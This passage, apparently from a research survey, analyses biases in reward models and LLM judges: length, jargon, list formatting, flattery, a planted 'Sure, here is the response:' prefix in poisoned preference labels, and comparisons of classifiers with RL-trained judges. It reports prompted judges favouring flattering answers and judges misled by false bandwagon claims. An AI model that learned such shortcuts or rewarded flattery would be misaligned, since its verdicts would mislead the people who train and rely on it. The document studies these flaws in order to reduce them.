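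Features that participants had not been asked about, such as length and formatting, explained about as much of the variation in ratings as measures designed to capture qualities like factuality and coherence. Neither group explained much. The model and the display position alone accounted for 19.5% of the variation within a conversation, and adding all twelve text features raised this to 25.6%, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

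Experts' choices are also associated with length. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analyzed clinicians' choices between answers to medical questions and found that the chosen answers tended to be longer. They then tried to predict 5,168 of the choices from different groups of features. Length, clarity and completeness together gave a fit of 0.588, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy and harmlessness gave 0.551.

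Elhassan and colleagues' term for the first group, "surface features", is too dismissive, because a doctor has good reason to want a clear and complete answer. The combined figure also doesn't show what length contributes alone, and the two groups overlap heavily, since all the features together reach only 0.731. Comparing each choice with the same clinician's ratings is more useful. Clinicians rated the answer they chose as less accurate than the other in only 2.1% of comparisons, but as no more accurate in 39%. In that 39%, something other than accuracy decided the choice, or at least broke a tie. The earlier calculations showed that a judge gains most from learning a quirk when there is a tie.

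Human labels are less consistent about agreement with the user. Chen and colleagues review earlier research that found people prefer answers that agree with them. But when Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to be more agreeable in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people chose the agreeable version only about half the time. The rewriting may have made the flattery easier to notice than it is in ordinary answers.

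The order of the answers can also affect a choice, so Chen and colleagues control for it. If annotators tend to choose the first answer and the dataset keeps the order they saw, a pairwise judge can learn to do the same. Liu and colleagues avoid this by randomly swapping the two answers, together with the label, before training, so that the annotators' bias remains only as noise in the labels.

### Labels from models

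Synthetic labels replace the annotators' quirks with a model's. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), language models wrote the hypotheses instead of crowd workers, and classifiers could still predict the labels from the hypotheses alone. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on the crowd-written ones in SNLI. Models thus seem to share artifacts, so mixing labels from several models may not cancel them out.

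Preference labels can reflect the biases of the model that chooses between the responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed their agreeable rewrites to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they had prompted, but not trained, to act as judges. These models chose the agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A dataset labeled by such a judge would contain a strong bias toward agreeable responses that was weak or absent in the human labels.

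Judges can also favor the answers of particular models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rate answers from the language model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models do. This holds among reward models trained on the same preference data, so at least part of this bias comes from the base model. A bias toward one model's answers can also come from the labels. Reward models trained on preference data for Tulu, an open family of models, favor Tulu's answers more than reward models trained on Skywork, a different collection of preference data.

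### "Flattery, Fluff, and Fog"

Bharadwaj and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of quirks in labels with biases in the classifiers trained on them. They studied five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrite the result to weaken it. They compared the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both versions.

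They gave the pairs to four classifiers and the three prompted judges. The classifiers had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork collection. The researchers also collected three human votes on each pair and took the majority. Crowd workers voted on four of the features, but the researchers voted on vagueness because those questions required knowledge of language-processing research.

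Averaged over the five features, the classifiers disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it roughly as often, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. The classifiers chose the more flattering version slightly less often than people did, unlike the prompted judges.

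The 39.4% measures more than bias, because a classifier and a group of people could each choose the flattering answer half the time but in different pairs. People also disagreed among themselves. On average, about 22% of individual votes went against the majority for their pair, even though each vote helped determine that majority. For length, the published agreement rate implies that only about one majority in six was unanimous. The human figures are rough estimates because each feature had only 100 pairs, and fewer after the researchers removed ties and split votes.

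Rewriting an answer to change one trait can also change others. The paper's example of a vague answer has a series of labeled headings that the specific version lacks, so some of the classifiers' apparent bias toward vagueness could be a bias toward structure.

### Comparing the classifiers with their labels

To find out where the biases came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork training data. When only one answer was a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4% of the time. These figures don't isolate quirks in the labels, because the pairs were not matched for quality. Some lists may have won because they were better answers, or because the user had asked for a list.

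The researchers describe the labels as human, but Skywork is a mixture that includes HelpSteer2, which people annotated, and OffsetBias, which its creators built to counteract known biases in judges. An average over all of Skywork can hide opposite quirks in the datasets it contains.

For each feature, the researchers also measured how the difference in its strength between two answers correlated with which answer was chosen. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model, so people tended slightly to avoid the features while the model favored them. The paper concludes that standard training magnifies subtle patterns in the labels. However, these averages compare the model with new annotators, who judged the rewritten pairs, and not with the labels it learned from.

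Some features fit that conclusion better than others, and jargon fits it best. The training labels slightly favored jargon, and the classifiers chose it much more often than the new annotators did. Technical terms often accompany real expertise in ordinary answers, so a classifier could easily have learned to treat them as a sign of expertise, but the rewrites added only the terms.

The preference for lists could rise from 65.5% in the labels to 89.5% in the classifiers without amplification, because even a classifier that matches its labels perfectly turns a 65.5% preference into the same verdict every time, as shown earlier. People also chose the structured rewrites about as often as the classifiers did. Length is the most puzzling case. Its correlation with the training labels was close to its correlation with human choices on the rewritten pairs, where people mostly preferred the shorter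 version. If the training labels did not favor length, the classifiers' preference for it probably came from elsewhere, perhaps their base models or an earlier stage of training. Testing the same models before they were trained on Skywork would have helped to settle this.

### Retraining the classifiers

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases by adding labeled pairs. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer and the label unchanged. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, in some cases added ordinary conversations, and fine-tuned the classifiers on this data.

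The classifiers' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often classifiers and people chose the rewritten answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The effects differed widely by feature. Changes are given in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

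| Feature | Change in how often classifiers chose the version with more of it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

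Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The classifiers favored long answers less, but didn't become noticeably better at predicting which ones people would choose. They already chose lists and flattery about as often as people did, or less often, so there was little to correct. Training another version on 1,500 pairs covering length, jargon and vagueness reduced all three biases at once and lowered its RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

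The experiment shows that a fairly small number of new labels can greatly change a classifier's biases. It doesn't show that the original labels caused those biases, since new labels could also suppress a bias the base model already had.

### A planted prefix

A cleaner way to establish the cause is to plant a quirk in the labels and see whether the classifier learns it. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They treat the phrase as a sycophantic opening, though it's closer to an eager stock phrase than to flattery.

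This made the phrase a strong predictor of the label. In 64% of pairs only the chosen answer would have it, and in 4% only the rejected one would. When exactly one answer had the phrase, that answer was thus the chosen one 94% of the time. A judge that picked the answer with the phrase in those pairs and guessed in the rest would agree with 80% of the training labels. A standard classifier trained on the original data agreed with 70.6% of the labels in the original test set, so looking for the phrase worked better than what the classifier normally learned about quality.

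For the test, the researchers added the phrase to 30% of all answers, chosen or rejected, so that it no longer carried information about which answer was preferred. The standard classifier's accuracy fell to 59.2%. Exactly one answer has the phrase in 42% of the test pairs. A classifier that always followed the phrase in those pairs, and judged the rest as well as before, would score about 62%, which suggests that the standard classifier had learned the quirk almost completely.

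The real classifier did slightly worse than that. The phrase may have left it less to learn from, since pairs that a classifier already predicts well produce only small updates. Average accuracy fell less on four benchmarks from other sources, by 5.8 points. A version of the classifier built to separate relevant from irrelevant features lost only 1.7 points on the original test set.

An important flaw in the experiment is that the base model changed along with the labels. Before training the classifiers, Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned their base model on conversations in which 80% of the assistant's messages began with the same phrase. The comparison classifier came from a base model without this training, so some of the drop could be bias inherited from the base model. Training a classifier from the fine-tuned base model on the original labels would separate the two effects.

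Liu and colleagues ran an earlier experiment without this problem. They added the same phrase to 10% of the chosen answers and none of the rejected ones, and did not modify the starting model. Their judge was a language model trained by supervised learning to output "A" or "B" without any reasoning. They then had it select the best of 8 or 64 answers, some of which began with the phrase. It selected those answers more often than a judge trained on data designed to remove artifacts. The phrase was a rare but almost perfectly reliable clue, which was apparently enough for the judge to learn it.

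Neither experiment included an RL-trained judge. The earlier argument about sampling implies that such a judge would learn to favor the phrase mainly from close pairs, and would be slow to start choosing terrible answers because they open with it.

### When a quirk is a preference

A regularity in the labels is a quirk only if it has nothing to do with quality, and that is doubtful for lists. People chose the more structured version nearly nine times out of ten, although the rewritten versions were meant to differ only in structure. If readers find lists easier to use, a list is a better answer in that respect, and a judge that favors lists has learned something true about its readers. Removing the preference could then do harm. Disagreement increased after retraining on lists, which suggests such harm, although the confidence interval for the increase includes zero.

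Gururangan and colleagues similarly write that artifacts in language inference don't make any particular example incorrect. A hypothesis containing "nobody" can contradict its premise, and an annotator who prefers a list may be making a sensible choice. The problem arises when a model applies the general pattern to a case where it doesn't hold.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had too few pairs where readers preferred paragraphs to show whether classifiers can recognize such cases. Disagreement was about 15%, and two judges that each chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, independently of each other, would disagree on only 19% of pairs. Most of the agreement therefore follows from the shared general preference for structure.

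The preference for length is also partly real. Chen and colleagues searched participants' written comments and found that at least 24% of participants had asked for a longer or more detailed response at some point, and 7% for a shorter one. Participants who asked for shorter responses in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their later ratings. This would be unlikely if length were only a superficial cue that misled people.

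But most people probably don't want length itself. When the longer version was a rewrite meant to add only words, people usually preferred the shorter one. Both results make sense if people want information and longer answers usually contain more of it. In PRISM, participants also perceived longer responses as somewhat more factual and informative, but these perceptions were almost unrelated to the density of names and numbers in a response. Length may therefore affect how informative an answer seems as well as how informative it is. The right length also depends on the task. Yang and colleagues found that standard classifiers for mathematics tended to give longer solutions lower scores.

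Some labels don't express a settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who gave one prompt 100 points and another 0, although both contained essentially the same harmful request in different technical terms. The paper treats a gap of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts as a sign that people are reacting to wording and making up their criteria as they go. A judge that reproduced such ratings would match the labels, but it might not have learned a preference that anyone holds.

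A fair test of bias therefore compares a judge with people on pairs that differ in only one feature, instead of requiring the feature to have no effect. By that standard, the classifiers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study had little or no overall list bias but a clear bias toward jargon. However, this standard treats the majority as correct. In the Skywork labels, the answer without a list won 34.5% of the time, and PRISM's participants differed consistently in how much they valued length. A judge trained on pooled labels learns the majority's preferences. If its verdicts also become nearly certain, a policy trained on them has little incentive to keep writing paragraphs for the people who prefer them.

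## Bias tests that compare classifiers with generative judges

The experiments described so far show classifiers learning quirks from their labels, but none included an RL-trained judge. In March 2026, Zhou and colleagues released JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that measures the same biases in classifiers and generative judges. They also trained one base model as each type on ordinary preference labels, which is the closest experiment so far to a direct test.

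### How JudgeBiasBench adds a bias

Zhou and colleagues sampled 500 human-labeled pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference for each of 12 biases. They then altered each pair so that a feature other than quality would lead a biased judge to favor the worse answer.

| Bias | Change to the pair | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Length | worse answer becomes wordier | 291 |
| Authority | worse answer gains citations or references | 380 |
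| Beauty | worse answer gains attractive formatting | 304 |
| Assertiveness | worse answer sounds more confident | 351 |
| Sycophancy | worse answer agrees with or flatters the user | 295 |
| Sentiment | worse answer has the more appealing emotional tone | 397 |
| Concreteness | worse answer gains figures and technical terms | 362 |
| Gender | better answer opens with a gender cue | 327 |
| Race | better answer opens with a racial cue | 297 |
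| Bandwagon | a note claims that most people prefer the worse answer | 500 |
| Superficial reflection | a "wait, let me think" phrase precedes the worse answer | 500 |
| Position | worse answer moves to first place | 500 |

For the first seven biases, a language model rewrites the text while trying to preserve its content. Suppose the question is whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. In the length test, the model adds a remark about a detailed examination of the decimals to the wrong answer. In the authority test, it adds a handbook citation to the wrong answer. The gender and race tests add a gender or race cue to the better answer, so a judge prejudiced against that group would switch to the other answer. The last three tests don't change the wording of either answer.

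Rewriting can accidentally make the worse answer better. When the researchers built similar pairs for training, for example, formatting a weak reply to "I want to argue with you" more attractively turned it into a useful guide to debating. For the nine biases that change an answer's text, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the altered answers and kept only the pairs where its choice matched the original human label. This left 3,004 of 4,500 pairs. The other three tests kept all their pairs, bringing the total to 4,504.

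Two doctoral students then checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found the intended feature in 95 and the original order of quality in 97. They knew the original labels, which may have made them more likely to confirm them. Because the filter removes every pair on which the added feature misled Gemini, the remaining pairs may be slightly easier for judges that resemble Gemini than for classifiers.

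As a formula, the bias sensitivity rate introduced earlier is

BSR = (pairs judged correctly before the change and wrongly after it) / (pairs judged correctly before the change).

If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right and misjudges 20 of those 80 after the change, its rate is 25%. Pairs it misjudged from the start don't count, so a lack of knowledge has less effect on the result.

Instability still raises the rate, so a judge with no bias would not necessarily score zero. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier, has a rate of 11.4%. The changes turned 288 of its correct verdicts wrong and 243 of its wrong verdicts right, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.056). Much of its 11.4% could therefore come from close calls that almost any rewording would reverse.

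### Eighteen finished judges

Zhou and colleagues tested 11 generative judges and 7 classifiers. The classifiers score each answer separately, so the last three tests don't apply to them and their averages cover only nine biases. Each average weights a bias by its number of pairs, so the published rates are enough to calculate the generative judges' averages on the same nine. The table gives rates in percent for some of the judges.

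| Judge | Type | Twelve biases | Shared nine | Length | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | prompted | 10.2 | 8.5 | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | prompted | 11.8 | 12.0 | 22.5 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | prompted | 22.2 | 20.8 | 41.2 | 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | prompted | 26.9 | 24.6 | 36.2 | 42.2 |
| Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | fine-tuned generative | 23.9 | 27.6 | 23.9 | 47.9 |
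| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | fine-tuned generative | 42.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | classifier | n/a | 11.4 | 12.5 | 22.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | classifier | n/a | 11.4 | 15.5 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | classifier | n/a | 26.6 | 31.8 | 38.4 |

Generative judges have both the lowest and the highest average rates, so it is hard to predict how biased a judge is from its type. The training data seem to matter more. An older Skywork classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B has a rate of 20.6%, while the newer one, trained on a larger and more carefully filtered collection, has a rate of 11.4%. On the shared nine biases, Qwen3-8B has a rate of 20.8% when used as a judge without further training, and the Skywork classifier built on it has a rate of 11.4%. Training a classifier on preference labels can therefore produce a judge that is less biased than its base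 model.

Comparing an average over twelve biases with an average over nine can also be misleading. Selene's rate of 23.9% over twelve biases looks more robust than the 26.6% over nine for the last classifier in the table. On the nine shared biases, Selene's rate is 27.6%, higher than any of the seven classifiers' rates.

The survey can't show how RL affects a judge, because the models it compares also differ in base model and training data. It included none of the four well-known RL-trained judges. DeepSeek-R1 did learn to reason through RL, but mainly on problems with checkable answers, not by matching preference labels.

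The classifiers' averages can mislead because a fifth of their pairs come from the gender and race tests. Zhou and colleagues found classifiers particularly sensitive to these cues, and one classifier from the Tulu family changed 55.0% of its correct verdicts in the race test. This may be prejudice, or the classifier may be lowering the score of an answer with an odd opening. Neither explanation has much to do with length or formatting.

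### One base model trained both ways

For the direct comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary preference pairs from GRAM-fine-tuning-65K, a public collection. They trained the RL judge with GRPO, using the usual match reward and subtracting 0.5 for a badly formatted judgment. They also trained two classifiers on the same pairs, each with a different loss function. They trained further judges of both kinds on data with deliberately biased answers added. All figures are percentages.

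| Judge | Training data | Correct before the change | Correct after the change | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-trained | ordinary | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| Classifier, hinge loss | ordinary | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 |
| Classifier, Bradley-Terry loss | ordinary | 74.3 | 58.4 | 30.4 |
| RL-trained | biased answers added | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| Classifier | biased answers added | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 |

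The base model's rate was 26.9% before training. RL on ordinary labels lowered it to 20.7%, while the first classifier ended at 33.3%. We would expect the opposite if RL taught judges the labels' quirks more strongly than classifier training did. The classifier was right on 77.0% of the unaltered pairs and the RL-trained judge on 73.1%, so the classifier was not simply a worse judge.

The classifier also scored higher than the RL-trained judge on four general benchmarks, including RewardBench (89.9% to 80.4%) and RM-Bench (69.8% to 61.8%). But the scoring was stricter for generative judges, which had to choose the right answer in both orders to get credit for a pair. If the RL-trained judge got one order right in every pair it failed on RM-Bench, its accuracy on single presentations would be 80.9%. Its actual single-presentation accuracy is somewhere between 61.8% and 80.9%, a range that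 includes the classifier's score, so this benchmark doesn't show which judge is more accurate. On RewardBench, the same calculation gives at most 90.2%, so the stricter scoring could account for the classifier's whole lead only if the RL-trained judge got one order right in nearly every pair it failed.

### Nine biases against twelve

The 20.7% covers twelve biases and the classifiers' rates cover nine. Zhou and colleagues report only averages for the judges they trained, so the RL-trained judge's rate on the shared nine is unknown, but it has an upper limit. If the judge had never changed a correct verdict in the other three tests, all its errors would fall on the shared nine, and its rate there would be

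20.7 × 4,504 / 3,004 = 31.0%.

That is still below the 33.3% of the classifier with hinge loss but slightly above the 30.4% of the classifier with Bradley-Terry loss, so the limit alone doesn't prove that the RL-trained judge is less biased than the standard kind of classifier. A tie with that classifier is possible but very unlikely, because the RL-trained judge would need to average about 1.3% in the three extra tests. The base model averaged 31.6% in those tests, and the lowest average among all 11 finished generative judges was 8.8%, for OpenAI's o4-mini.

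Overall accuracy supports the same conclusion, and random changes in either direction cancel out in it. The alterations lowered the RL-trained judge's accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 15.9 for the Bradley-Terry classifier and 20.1 for the other classifier. Even if the judge's whole loss came from the nine shared tests, its accuracy on those tests would have fallen by only 12.3 points. For its loss on those nine to match the Bradley-Terry classifier's, the judge would have to become about 7 points more accurate on the other three tests after alterations meant to mislead it.

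RL probably made the judge more robust than its own base model on the nine shared tests, but this is less certain because the averages don't prove it. The base model's rate on those nine was 24.6%. The trained judge's rate would be higher than that if its average on the other three tests were below 12.8%. Of the finished generative judges, only DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are below that level.

The averages also don't rule out a stronger length bias, because length accounts for only 291 of the 4,504 pairs. If RL had doubled the judge's sensitivity to length from 36.2% to 72.4%, the overall rate would have risen by 2.3 points, and modest improvements on the other pairs could easily have offset that. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about any particular bias, though it is good evidence about the average of many.

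### Other differences between the two judges

The hinge loss is not the Bradley-Terry loss described earlier. For a score gap g between the chosen and the rejected answer, it is

loss = max(0, m − g),

where m is a fixed margin. A pair stops contributing once the chosen answer leads by m. In the earlier example of lists and paragraphs, the average loss keeps falling until the list leads by the full margin, so this loss favors maximizing, much as the match reward does. In theory, the verdicts should still be the same as with the Bradley-Terry loss. In practice, changing the loss lowered the rate by 2.9 points, which is small next to the gap between either classifier and the RL-trained judge.

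A bigger problem for the comparison is that the generative judge learned from reasoning written by GPT-4o. Before RL, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it on a small number of GPT-4o's judgments, but they didn't do this for the classifiers. This fine-tuning alone only lowered the rate from the base model's 26.9% to 26.4%, so it probably doesn't explain the later improvement by itself. It could still have taught the judge better ways of reasoning that RL then reinforced.

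The classifiers' rise above the base model's 24.6% is also hard to attribute to one cause. Part of it may come from the ordinary labels, which the researchers did not check for quirks. Part may also come from the change in method, since the base model compared both answers and gave its verdict as text, while a classifier scores each answer separately through a newly trained layer. An untrained classifier can't serve as a baseline because its scores would be random.

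The ordinary-data comparison also covered only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues got a similar rate, 31.2%, with a Llama-3.1-8B classifier trained with the hinge loss, so the high rate is not unique to Qwen. The published confidence intervals for finished judges are about ±1.5 points, but they reflect the choice of test pairs, not variation between training runs.

### Adding biased answers to the training data

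The last two rows of the table come from what Zhou and colleagues call bias-aware training. For biases in an answer's text, GPT-4o wrote extra rejected answers that contained subtle errors and strongly displayed the feature in question. GPT-4o then checked that the original chosen answer was still better. The generative judge learned from these pairs by GRPO, as before. The classifier learned to score the chosen answer c above the whole set of rejected answers r, with the loss

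−log [ exp(s(c)/τ) / ( exp(s(c)/τ) + Σ exp(s(r)/τ) ) ],

where s is the score and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. With a single rejected answer, this is the Bradley-Terry loss with rescaled scores, which is how the researchers obtained the Bradley-Terry classifier in the table.

The two kinds of judge ended up close, at 10.8% for RL and 12.2% for the classifier. A classifier trained with the hinge loss on the same extra data reached 14.4%, so most of the improvement came from the data and not from the new loss. The gap of roughly 10 to 13 points under ordinary labels seems to reflect what each kind of judge learns when the labels don't rule out a shortcut. Both can learn to avoid the shortcut when the labels explicitly contradict it. OffsetBias, an earlier and more general collection of flawed but attractive answers, helped less, lowering the classifier's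 rate only from 33.3% to 29.6%.

The low rates may overstate the success. Both judges became about 5 points more accurate after the changes that were meant to mislead them. In the added training data, the superficial features mostly appeared in worse answers, so the judges may have learned to count confidence or neat formatting against an answer. The benchmark would not detect this reversed bias, because its text features also appear mainly in the worse answer. A test that added the same features to the better answer would detect it.

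The RL-trained judge's rate changed unevenly as more biased pairs were added. It was 10.8% with one biased pair for every four ordinary ones, 15.1% with two, 11.1% with three and 11.9% with four. Nothing obvious explains the jump at two, so repeated runs probably differ by several points. Variation of that size is larger than the difference between the two kinds of judge after bias-aware training, but much smaller than the difference on ordinary data.

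When Zhou and colleagues applied bias-aware training to Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the classifiers had low bias rates at every size, while the generative judges' rates fell as the models grew. Small RL-trained judges may therefore be more biased than classifiers of the same size, even after this training.

### The same labels without reinforcement learning

Some of the RL-trained judge's advantage could come from being generative and not from RL. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compares a classifier and a generative judge trained from the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model on the same 400,000 labeled pairs. The generative judge learned by supervised training to read both answers and output "A" or "B" without reasoning.

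On 1,000 new pairs from the same source as the training labels, the classifier was right 69.3% of the time and the generative judge 66.8%. On RewardBench, whose pairs come from elsewhere, the generative judge did better, with 80.0% against the classifier's 74.1%. Among the 3-billion-parameter versions, the classifier also led on pairs from the training source, 68.3% to 65.3%, and the generative judge led on RewardBench, 78.8% to 72.8%. These results are consistent with the classifier having learned more of its labels' quirks.

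Fit and transfer can improve together. Adding a language-modeling loss to the larger classifier's training raised its accuracy to 72.7% on familiar data and 77.4% on RewardBench, but the same addition made the smaller classifier worse on both.

The loss functions can't explain the difference either, because they are almost the same. If Z_a and Z_b are the values that the generative judge computes for "A" and "B", its loss when A is the preferred answer is −log σ(Z_a − Z_b), the Bradley-Terry formula again. Wang, Gan and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain by giving a share ε of the credit to the other letter. The loss becomes

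−log σ(Z_a − Z_b) + ε(Z_a − Z_b),

and the added term penalizes very large gaps. With ε at 0.1, a judge trained on labels that always favored A would stop at 90% certainty. Smoothing alone raised the plain generative judge's RewardBench accuracy only from 80.0% to 80.7%. The final GRAM judge, which had also learned to write pairs of answers before seeing any labels, reached 85.1%.

A further test used each judge to select the best of up to 244 answers, and two scoring models then rated the selected answers. The first was trained on the same kind of labels as the judges and measured how well the answers fit those labels. The second was trained on labels made for the test's own domain and stood in for true quality. The classifier's selections scored well on the first measure and less well on the second. For both the plain classifier and the plain generative judge, scores on the second measure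 fell once there were more than about 54 candidates, so choosing from a larger pool eventually favored answers that the judge overrated.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* offers a possible explanation for the classifier's weakness. Labels omit the reason for a choice, so the classifier relies on patterns from similar pairs and from the dataset as a whole. These patterns work best for visible qualities that matter nearly everywhere, such as style, politeness and detail. But the generative judge in *GRAM* had no more information about the reasons than the classifier did, so its advantage more likely came from comparing the answers side by side or from keeping the language model's already trained output layer.

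*RRC* compares a classifier with a generative judge that does reason. Both learned from the 40,500 labels in HelpSteer3, but the generative judge also learned from human-written explanations of the choices. It ranked answers much better than the classifier on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons. But it had almost no advantage at first as a source of reward for training a policy. With 3-billion-parameter judges, the policy scored 31.4% on AlpacaEval2, a chat benchmark, when trained with the generative judge's rewards and 30.5% when trained with the classifier's.

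The reward in that run was the probability that the judge gave to its verdict. After the judge writes an argument, this probability tends to approach certainty, so it no longer shows whether an answer is slightly or much better. When the reward was instead based on how many competing answers each answer beat, the policy's score rose to 36.4%. The result concerns how to turn verdicts into rewards, and the extra explanations make it a poor test of what the labels alone teach.

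Generative judges can also depend more than classifiers on the form of their training data. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) divided one training set into four groups by answer length and trained both kinds of judge on each group. The classifiers' accuracy hardly changed, while the generative judges tended to be more accurate after training on longer answers. This experiment measured accuracy on long texts, not length bias, but it is evidence against assuming that a superficial property of the training data won't affect a generative judge.

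### Reasoning as a defense against bias

A judge that compares answers in text might be less biased if it also writes out its reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares judging with and without a thinking mode on 1,000 samples from RewardBench, varying features such as length, order and claimed majority opinion. Thinking made the verdicts more consistent for every bias tested. Without it, they were least consistent when length was added, averaging 73.86%.

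Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on R1's outputs with the original Llama. In their bandwagon test, they falsely told the models that most people favored the wrong answer. R1's accuracy on one set of preference pairs fell from 73% to 37%, and the researchers write that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to this bias.

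The paper's own figures suggest otherwise, since the reasoning model lost fewer points to the false statement in seven of the eight comparisons. Averaged over four sets of preference pairs, R1 lost 20.5 points and V3 lost 32.5, while the Llama-based reasoning model lost 27.8 and the original Llama lost 36.5. Reasoning usually reduced the bias, but a large bias remained. Robustness didn't require reasoning, because GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning stage, lost only about 7 points.

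The results for false authority were mixed. When the researchers attached authoritative support to wrong answers to factual questions, R1 lost 11 points on average and V3 lost 22. In the Llama family, the reasoning model lost about 20 points and the original Llama about 14. On preference pairs, such support often raised accuracy, perhaps because the judge checked an answer more carefully when its citation looked suspicious.

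Wang, Lou and colleagues also found that inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two answers made judges more likely to choose the second. They suggest that training on long chains of reasoning leads models to favor text that sounds like reflection. In JudgeBiasBench, which includes this test, reasoning models do not appear especially vulnerable. R1's rate is 11.4% and o4-mini's is 8.5%, compared with 33.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 13.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

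These tests isolate the effect of reasoning better than the effect of RL. The Llama-based model learned to reason by imitating R1, and neither reasoning model was trained to match the preference labels used in the tests, so any bias the models show can't have come from a reward for matching those labels. The results do make it plausible that written reasoning partly explains the low rate of Zhou and colleagues' RL-trained judge.

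### Results on RM-Bench

RM-Bench could show directly whether a judge relies on length and formatting. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), each correct and wrong answer in the benchmark comes in three styles: plain, longer, and longer with Markdown formatting. Pairing each correct version with each wrong one gives nine pairs per question, which fall into three groups.

- In easy pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
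- In normal pairs, both answers have the same style.
- In hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

A judge that ignores style should do about equally well on all three groups, while one that favors elaborate answers will do well on the easy pairs and poorly on the hard ones. Both kinds of judge can have the same average over the groups. For example, a judge with accuracies of 95%, 80% and 56% has the same average as one with 77% throughout, although only the first has a strong style bias.

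Published comparisons often give only that average. In *Think Twice* (2025), RM-R1, an RL-trained judge with 32 billion parameters, scores 83.9% on RM-Bench, while INF-ORM, a classifier with 70 billion parameters, scores 70.9%. The classifier reaches 95.1% on RewardBench, so its lower score on RM-Bench is consistent with style misleading it. But RM-Bench also contains mathematics and code questions, where a judge that works through the problem has an advantage. The two judges also differ in base model and training data.

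When Chen and colleagues developed RM-R1, they trained the same model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, on the same full dataset in two ways. One was supervised learning to output only the verdict. The other was their full method, which imitates stronger models' reasoning and then applies RL. On RewardBench, the verdict-only judge scored 90.9% and the full method 91.4%. The gap was larger on RM-Bench, at 75.4% and 79.1%. Both judges were generative, so the comparison doesn't test classifiers. The larger gain on RM-Bench could come from resisting elaborate style or from solving more of the mathematics problems.

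Some newer results favor classifiers. *RMGAP* (2026) tested whether 24 reward models could adapt to different preferences, using prompts in several wordings and 4,388 responses with controlled styles. Classifiers offered the best balance between accuracy and consistency, and generative judges did much worse on writing tasks. Style is often part of the quality of writing, so a judge that had learned to discount style might do badly on these tasks. The overall results don't show whether this happened.

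An example from Chen and colleagues shows how RL can leave a judge focused on the wrong qualities. Two chatbots had listed the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, and the first list included some that aren't typical, such as vision loss. A 14-billion-parameter judge trained by RL without first imitating stronger models preferred that list, praising it as comprehensive, clear and organized. RM-R1, which had first imitated stronger models, gave accuracy the most weight and chose the other list. The researchers picked this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often either judge makes such a mistake.

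## Position bias before and after reinforcement learning

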